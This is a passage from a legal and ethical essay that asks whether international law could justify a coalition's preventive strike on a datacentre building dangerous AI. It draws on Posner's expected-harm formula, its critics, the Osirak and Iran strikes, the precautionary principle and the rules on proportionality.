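Governments that want a war can invent risk estimates to justify it. Doyle wrote that subjective standards of prevention are "much too likely to be self-serving", in a passage quoted in *Striking First*, the Cato Institute's review of his book. The review describes his proposals as a radical change to existing norms and criticizes his four standards for leaving out procedural and institutional criteria. The second criticism seems a little harsh, since in his talk Doyle would have an American president go to Congress and the Security Council before striking. But procedure can't do much about a false estimate if the government that made it also controls the evidence.

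Even an honest government may have no reliable estimates to put into the formula. Richard Posner concedes that the likelihood and magnitude of a future attack are hard to gauge, and he mentions the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He doesn't think this difficulty is a compelling argument against preventive war. His view holds where the likely errors are small compared with the gap between costs and benefits, as in his example of 5 against 35, but in the datacentre case plausible estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

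Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, passes on a satirical answer to Posner. Its fictional author, the Medium Lobster, admits that the probability of an attack from the moon is minuscule, but argues that such an attack would end civilisation and wipe out the human race, so Posner's formula favours invading the moon first. This is a version of Pascal's mugging applied to war. The satire is unfair to the worried researchers who put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, but it shows what a legal rule would permit if governments could supply any probability they liked.

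Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) makes the more general point that Posner assumes perfectly rational decision-makers, who would do best by calculating every case separately. Real governments are not perfectly rational, so they may get better results from a simple rule against starting wars, even though the rule will sometimes be wrong. A defender of the strike can answer that nobody would survive to learn from a mistake that led to extinction. This is a fair reply if the coalition can identify the exceptional case, but the critics doubt that it can.

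The objection I find hardest to answer on the coalition's behalf would be that its rivals can use the formula too.

 

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the coalition will bomb it, causing it a loss of 100. By Posner's reasoning, it may destroy the coalition's bombers first if its loss from doing so is less than 50. The coalition can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike sooner, and the owner can foresee that too. Doyle warned that unless states agree on what counts as a threat, each will be pre-empting the others' preventive strikes. Wachter lists wars that could follow if every state adopted the Bush administration's approach, including ones between India and Pakistan and between China and Taiwan.

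The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Becker/Posner Forget the Golden Rule* (2004) makes a similar objection. It grants that a state may need to act before an attack, but objects to a rule that lets each state judge for itself the risk it faces. A coalition could reduce this problem by applying the formula only to threats of extinction and having neutral inspectors supply the figures. But counting chips wouldn't tell inspectors the probability that a system built with them will kill everyone.

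### Has any state or court adopted such a test?

The International Court of Justice has never decided whether a war was lawful by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. The closest a government has come to endorsing that method is in the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which said that a greater threat made a stronger case for acting early, even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. According to Just Security, the Bush administration's reading allowed force even where the probability of a future attack was "relatively low". The article's author knew of no Obama administration official who had endorsed that reading.

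Britain, America's closest ally, also rejected the doctrine. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the government that international law recognised no broad right to pre-empt future dangers. Britain instead based its legal case for the war on Security Council resolutions.

Bethlehem's principles have had more success. The British and Australian governments drew on them in 2017, and American officials had used similar factors the year before. These governments accept that the probability and scale of an attack can help to show that it is imminent, which is a much weaker claim than that a sufficiently terrible threat need not be imminent at all.

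Israel came close to making that argument after it bombed Osirak in 1981. Its ambassador told the Security Council that the scope of self-defence had widened as weapons became more destructive. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested, but Israel said nothing about the raid for a decade, so there was no legal claim for other governments to accept.

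### The strikes on Iran

The bombing of Iran in June 2025 tested the same ideas. Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States invoked the collective defence of Israel and said it wanted to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon. Both stressed how grave the danger was, but Israel also called it imminent rather than simply arguing that a grave enough danger makes imminence unnecessary.

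The evidence on likelihood was weak. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Using one would have required several further decisions. A test based on expected harm would therefore have depended on guesses about what Iran's leaders might choose to do years later.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued that Israel's attack on Iran was unlawful even on the broadest plausible view of anticipatory self-defence. On that view, a state may use force if it has reached its last chance to stop an attack that its enemy has committed to. He saw little evidence that Iran had committed to one. The coalition would fail the same test if the AI's owner intended no attack, however dangerous the AI was.

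Defenders of the strikes also argued that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. If so, Israel didn't need to justify starting a war, and lawyers could go straight to whether its response was necessary and proportionate. The coalition can't make the same argument because it has no earlier attack to cite.

Anyone who agrees with Milanovic that there was no right of self-defence has no need to assess proportionality, which only limits that right. For those who disagree, the result depends on the aim of the attack, as it does under Kretzmer's means-end test. Bombing three nuclear sites is fairly easy to justify by the aim of stopping a weapons programme. The wider attack of February 2026 is much harder to justify by that aim alone, especially since the first raids had already damaged the programme. Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons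 in either case, so the strikes gave lawyers little reason to settle how such a reply should count towards proportionality.

### Precaution and expected civilian harm

Environmental law has a rule for acting under uncertainty. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The coalition could argue that the same reasoning should apply to AI.

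The rule is weaker than it sounds. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the border between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty in dispute, but did not reverse the burden of proof. By that reasoning, the owner would not have to prove its AI safe. The declaration is also meant for measures whose main drawback is their cost, such as limits on pollution. A raid that could start a nuclear war risks irreversible damage too, and uncertainty about that damage does not justify ignoring it either.

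An older dispute over dams on the Danube is closer to the coalition's problem. Hungary stopped work it had promised Czechoslovakia it would do, and pleaded a state of necessity because it feared for its water supply and environment. In 1997 the Court held that the peril had to be grave and imminent, so uncertain fears were not enough. But it added that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is shown to be certain and inevitable.

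Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would fit that description if he could prove it, but a 10 per cent risk would not. The plea would still fail if the coalition's act seriously impaired an essential interest of the owner or of the international community as a whole, and exposing the world to a nuclear war might well do that. Kreß argues that the plea can't excuse the use of force anyway.

The law on single attacks within a war looks more promising, because it explicitly concerns expectations. A commander must not launch an attack if the civilian harm he expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Whether he acted lawfully depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, not on later events. This test is close to the evidence-relative standard in ethics.

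The rule does not specify how many civilian lives a given military advantage can justify. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh the two the same way. They might still agree about extreme cases, such as destroying a village to kill one soldier. The strike is not lopsided in that way, because the possible losses on both sides of the comparison are enormous.

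The words "concrete and direct" also make it hard to count a small fall in the probability of extinction as a military advantage, because that fall would depend on what the datacentre's owner and other developers did over many years. The rule covers civilian harm incidental to the attack, and it is far from clear that this includes cities the enemy later chooses to destroy. A commander might therefore weigh disabling a datacentre against the deaths of twenty-five people working there and find the raid lawful, without considering either extinction or nuclear war.
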